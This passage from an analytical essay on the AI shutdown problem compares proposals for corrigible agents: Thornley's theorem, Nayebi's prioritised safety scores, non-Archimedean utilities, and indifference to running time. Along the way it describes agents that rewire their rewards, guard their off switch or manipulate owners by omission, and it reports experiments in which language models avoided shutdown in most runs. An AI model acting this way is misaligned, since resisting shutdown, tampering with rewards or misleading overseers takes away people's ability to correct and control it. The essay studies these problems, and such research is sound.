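The coffee-fetching robot breaks the second requirement when it disables its switch, and the same reasoning can lead a robot to press its own shutdown button. Suppose someone has a 30 per cent chance of pressing the button, and guarding it cuts that chance to 10 per cent. A robot that expects its remaining work to be worth 10 and shutdown to be worth 0 guards the button, but if it expects the work to be worth −10, it tries to press the button itself.

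Thornley proves that an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers staying on to being shut down and meets six conditions. Five concern orderly preferences and planning. For example, the agent's preferences must be transitive, and it must plan by predicting its own later choices. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

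### Five scores in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, works from an older and longer list by Nate Soares and colleagues. Besides Thornley's requirements, it includes the condition that any helpers or successors the agent builds must also respect shutdown. Nayebi first argues that no agent maximising a single stream of rewards can meet all five conditions on the list in every problem of a certain class. These are POMDPs with three special features:

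- The agent can choose OFF, which gives a reward of 0 for ever.
- It can choose REWIRE, which replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people, but the reward function scores them slightly above zero.

The proof compares total discounted rewards. Suppose genuine rewards are at most 1 a round and the discount factor is 0.9, so they total at most 10. If rewiring gives 3 a round from the next round on, it is worth 27, so the agent rewires. OFF is worth 0, so the agent avoids it whenever it expects a positive total from continuing. For the third feature, Nayebi adds a state that gives half the rewired reward and lies beyond a catastrophe. That state is worth 13.5 here, so an agent that cannot rewire goes through the catastrophe to reach it.

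The result applies less widely than it may seem to. An assistance agent gains nothing by tampering with a reward signal, because it never observes its reward and instead scores the state of the world under each candidate θ. OFF is also the agent's own action in this model, and declining to choose it is weaker resistance than blocking a human who presses a button. The catastrophic states do affect assistance agents, because a harm that scores above zero under every candidate reflects the same mistake as leaving sentimental value off the list.

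Nayebi's remedy splits the reward into five scores:

1. Deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. Usefulness on the task.

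The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that a lower-priority score can't outweigh a higher-priority one. If the household robot's task score runs from −10 to 10 with a weight of 1, and the smallest possible side effect counts as a full point, weights of 43, 23, 22 and 21 for the other four scores satisfy his conditions. Waiting and acting then differ by 86 on the weighted first score, but by at most 20 on the task score. The robot therefore asks about the letters even though its doubt is zero. If the owner errs 10 per cent of the time, her expected loss falls from 10 to 1.

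Deferring in this way doesn't guarantee a good result. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything, so the robot waits, tells the truth and does harm. To prove that people benefit, he borrows conditions from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023), which counts a shutdown problem as solved if the human's expected utility is not negative. The human must be vigilant, meaning she says no whenever, given what she knows, the action is worth less than shutting down. Shutting down must also have non-negative value on average. Vigilance is an assumption about how people behave, so the guarantee of benefit still needs an accurate human model, though the guarantee of deference doesn't.

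The robot can also steer a vigilant person. In the last step of Nayebi's proof, it picks whichever truthful message leads to the best task score, given how the human will respond. If the task score treats papers as clutter, the robot has reason to mention that nobody has opened the box for six years and to leave out that it contains handwriting. Nayebi recognises that a truthful message can omit crucial information and relies on the low-impact score to cover this. That score helps only if the designer included a goal that the omission would damage. *The Veto Variable* describes a similar gap in a machine that has the correct goal, human welfare, and is certain of it. The machine has no reason to kill anyone, but it may gain by manipulating the few people who hold the switch, because their welfare is a tiny part of the total.

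The guarantee weakens when the agent acts many times, because later rewards can add up to more than the gap between the weights. Nayebi can prevent this by raising the weights only if the discount factor is below a threshold that is never higher than a third, so a reward three rounds away counts for less than 4 per cent of its value. For more patient agents, such as the one Shah imagines learning for a thousand years, Nayebi relies on limiting the size of the rewards. The proofs allow for errors in learned scores, but the limit on those errors must hold in every possible situation, including those missing from the training data.

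So the designer fixes the four safety scores, their weights and the goals that count toward low impact, and evidence about the owner changes none of them. In Spizzirri's terms, this is another closed specification. But the designer no longer has to list everything people care about just to make the robot ask.

### Gaps in preferences and strict priorities

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) keep preference uncertainty and add to it. In their version of the off-switch game, the robot infers the human's utility function from a set of her choices that she sends it.

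| | Robot certain of her preferences | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Human who errs | Deferring is never best | Deferring is sometimes best |

The bottom row confirms the earlier result that a fallible person keeps control only if the robot is uncertain, though uncertainty is not sufficient. Benavoli and colleagues therefore warn against robots that keep only a single best estimate of what people want. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, such a robot never deferred, while robots that approximated Bayes' rule sometimes did. This partly answers Neth's worry that exact updating is intractable. But the simulated preferences came from the same family of functions that the robots assumed, so the test didn't include a wrong prior. The claim that uncertainty is necessary also holds only for a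 robot whose sole aim is to maximise the person's utility, so it doesn't cover Nayebi's robot, which waits without any uncertainty.

Their first addition is incomplete preferences. The owner, for example, can't rank keeping the letters against using the space for a desk. Suppose she cares about family memory and about having a useful room. The letters score 8 for memory and 1 for usefulness, and the desk scores 1 and 8. If a questionnaire forces her to choose, her answers may vary because she weighs memory more heavily one day and usefulness the next. A robot that assumes she has a single scale treats this variation as error. If it puts her error rate at 20 per cent, it stops asking about any box where its doubt is below 0.2, although she has made no mistake.

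Benavoli and colleagues would let the person answer "neither" and have the robot learn both scales. One option then beats another only if it is better on both. They prove that with a rational person, no alternative beats deferring in this sense. This doesn't prove that deferring is best, since the robot may find that nothing beats acting either. They expect the robot to take no action when it can't rank its options, and to defer more often because two scales are harder to learn than one.

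Their second addition concerns how much weight a shutdown order should have. Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, meaning that enough small gains always add up to more than one large gain. Suppose the owner tells a robot to stop, and it can either stop now or finish clearing the boxes first. If each box is worth 10 and the designer gives a bonus of 100 for stopping, the robot stops with nine boxes left but carries on with eleven. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because any two ways of obeying would both be worth infinity and the robot would have no reason to prefer good work to bad.

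The remedy is to score each option with a pair of numbers and compare the second numbers only if the first are equal. Stopping now scores (1, 0) and finishing eleven boxes scores (0, 110), so the robot stops. Between options with the same first number, it can still prefer good work. Utilities like these are non-Archimedean, because no gain in the second number makes up for a loss in the first. Nayebi's weights are large but finite, which is why his approach has trouble with patient agents.

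The first number must depend on the instruction. When the owner tells the robot to carry on, carrying on has to score 1, or the robot would have a reason to shut itself down. Benavoli and colleagues show that a robot can fail to learn this from people's choices, for instance if the data omit the instructions. They therefore suggest building in the first number and learning only the second.

Strict priority has its own drawbacks. They note that a robot forbidden above all else to kill might refuse to drive, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider a shutdown order more manageable because it is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as a pilot can take over when an autopilot stops. But their model assumes that a robot that chooses to obey always succeeds. If running an errand slightly raised the chance of missing an order, strict priority would rule out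 the errand, however useful it was.

They leave open how to build such utilities into a real system. Labelling an instruction as having priority is not enough. They cite experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who told language models to allow shutdown. Most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence.

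### An agent that doesn't care how long it runs

Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between courses of events of the same length. It would rather tidy well for an hour than badly for an hour, but it has no preference between tidying for one hour and tidying for two. It therefore has no reason to put effort into delaying its shutdown. *The Veto Variable* notes that this avoids the usual argument for shutdown resistance by rejecting its premise that the agent maximises expected utility.

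Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents on this principle in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to lengthen the game. According to Thorstad, the agents learned to choose almost at random between game lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

Thorstad objects that this carries a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a longer one offers two. An agent that chooses between them at random collects 1.5 on average, while an ordinary agent extends the game and collects 2. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the random agent would average 50.5 and the ordinary one 100. Similarly, a household robot that chose at random might not recharge before a long job, even though the household would want it to. The design doesn't need an accurate model of what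 people want, but it does need training that produces the same indifference in situations the agent has never encountered.

### Must designers solve the whole problem?

Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk depends on a narrower problem. His agent must shut down on request when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, must not try to prevent such requests, and must otherwise be competent. He drops Thornley's ban on causing shutdown, since it might be good for an agent about to cause a catastrophe to encourage people to stop it.

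He also points out that nobody has asked the agents in Thornley's theorem to shut down. In the guarded-button example, the chance of a press is the same whether the robot's work is good or harmful. An actual request is evidence that the work may be harmful, as in an assistance game. Suppose the robot sees one chance in 10,000 that its work, otherwise worth 10, will end in a disaster worth −10,000. Continuing is worth about 9. If an urgent request raises that chance to 1 in 100, continuing is worth about −90, and the robot prefers to be shut down. An agent that respects people's wishes also has a reason to avoid tampering with the button after a request, so it no longer meets Thornley's sixth condition.

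Thorstad concludes that shutdown is hard to secure in such cases only if agents are badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, and that anyone who expects such agents has to argue for it. He has a point about gross errors, because a prior that allows for disaster and for people being right about it needs far less detail than one that covers everything they value. But a shutdown request affects the robot only through its prior and its model of humans. A robot that gives the disaster a probability of zero learns nothing from the request. A robot that doesn't recognise a catastrophe can't follow a rule that applies only to catastrophes, so designers would have to make it obey shutdown requests in other cases too.

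He is also cautious about Schlatter's experiments. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs while working through maths problems. An instruction to allow shutdown cut these rates to 2, 0 and 72 per cent respectively. In a separate study, Google DeepMind researchers eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. None of the tasks in Schlatter's study involved serious harm, so the results are weak evidence either way about catastrophes. They also don't cover later models.

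### What each proposal needs to get right

| Proposal | What may be wrong | What must be right | Relation to preference uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five scores in order of priority | The task score, including any prior and human model in it | The four safety scores and their weights, and a vigilant human if people are to benefit | Can work alongside it, but deference no longer depends on it |
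| Shutdown order before everything else | What the robot has learned about the task | Recognition of the order, and a safe state to stop in | Works alongside it |
| No preference about running time | Beliefs about what people want | Training that carries over to new situations | Replaces it as the reason to accept shutdown |
| Request as evidence of catastrophe | Most details of people's preferences | Some probability of disaster, and trust in people's warnings | Depends on it |

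These designs also protect people at different moments. A robot that stops only when told can throw out the letters while the owner is at work. Nayebi's robot prevents this by asking first, but it then has the same problem as Freedman and Gleave's home robot, which asks even before it picks up a mug.

A defender of assistance games would object that this loses value when people err. As before, if the robot's doubt of 0.05 is justified, the owner loses 0.5 per box when the robot asks about every box. Under Nayebi's proof, the robot must wait for any human, however unreliable, so the self-driving car would have to defer to the toddler. The defender may prefer the near-corrigible behaviour that uncertainty already provides.

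Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often the robot's model is wrong. Let q be the chance that the owner wants a box for a reason missing from the robot's list. Asking saves her 9 in those cases and loses her 0.5 in the others, so always asking is better if q is above about 5 per cent. If the mistake were worth −1,000 instead of −10, asking would save 900 and the threshold would be about 0.06 per cent.

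The defender can reply that a designer who knows q should add it to the prior. If q is 5 per cent, this raises the robot's doubt from 0.05 to about 0.1, the level at which it starts asking unprompted. That works for a yes-or-no question about a box, but not for wishes that nobody has described, because adding "none of the above" to a prior doesn't cover them. A rule that makes the robot stop when told doesn't need a description of those wishes, but someone still has to notice the mistake in time.
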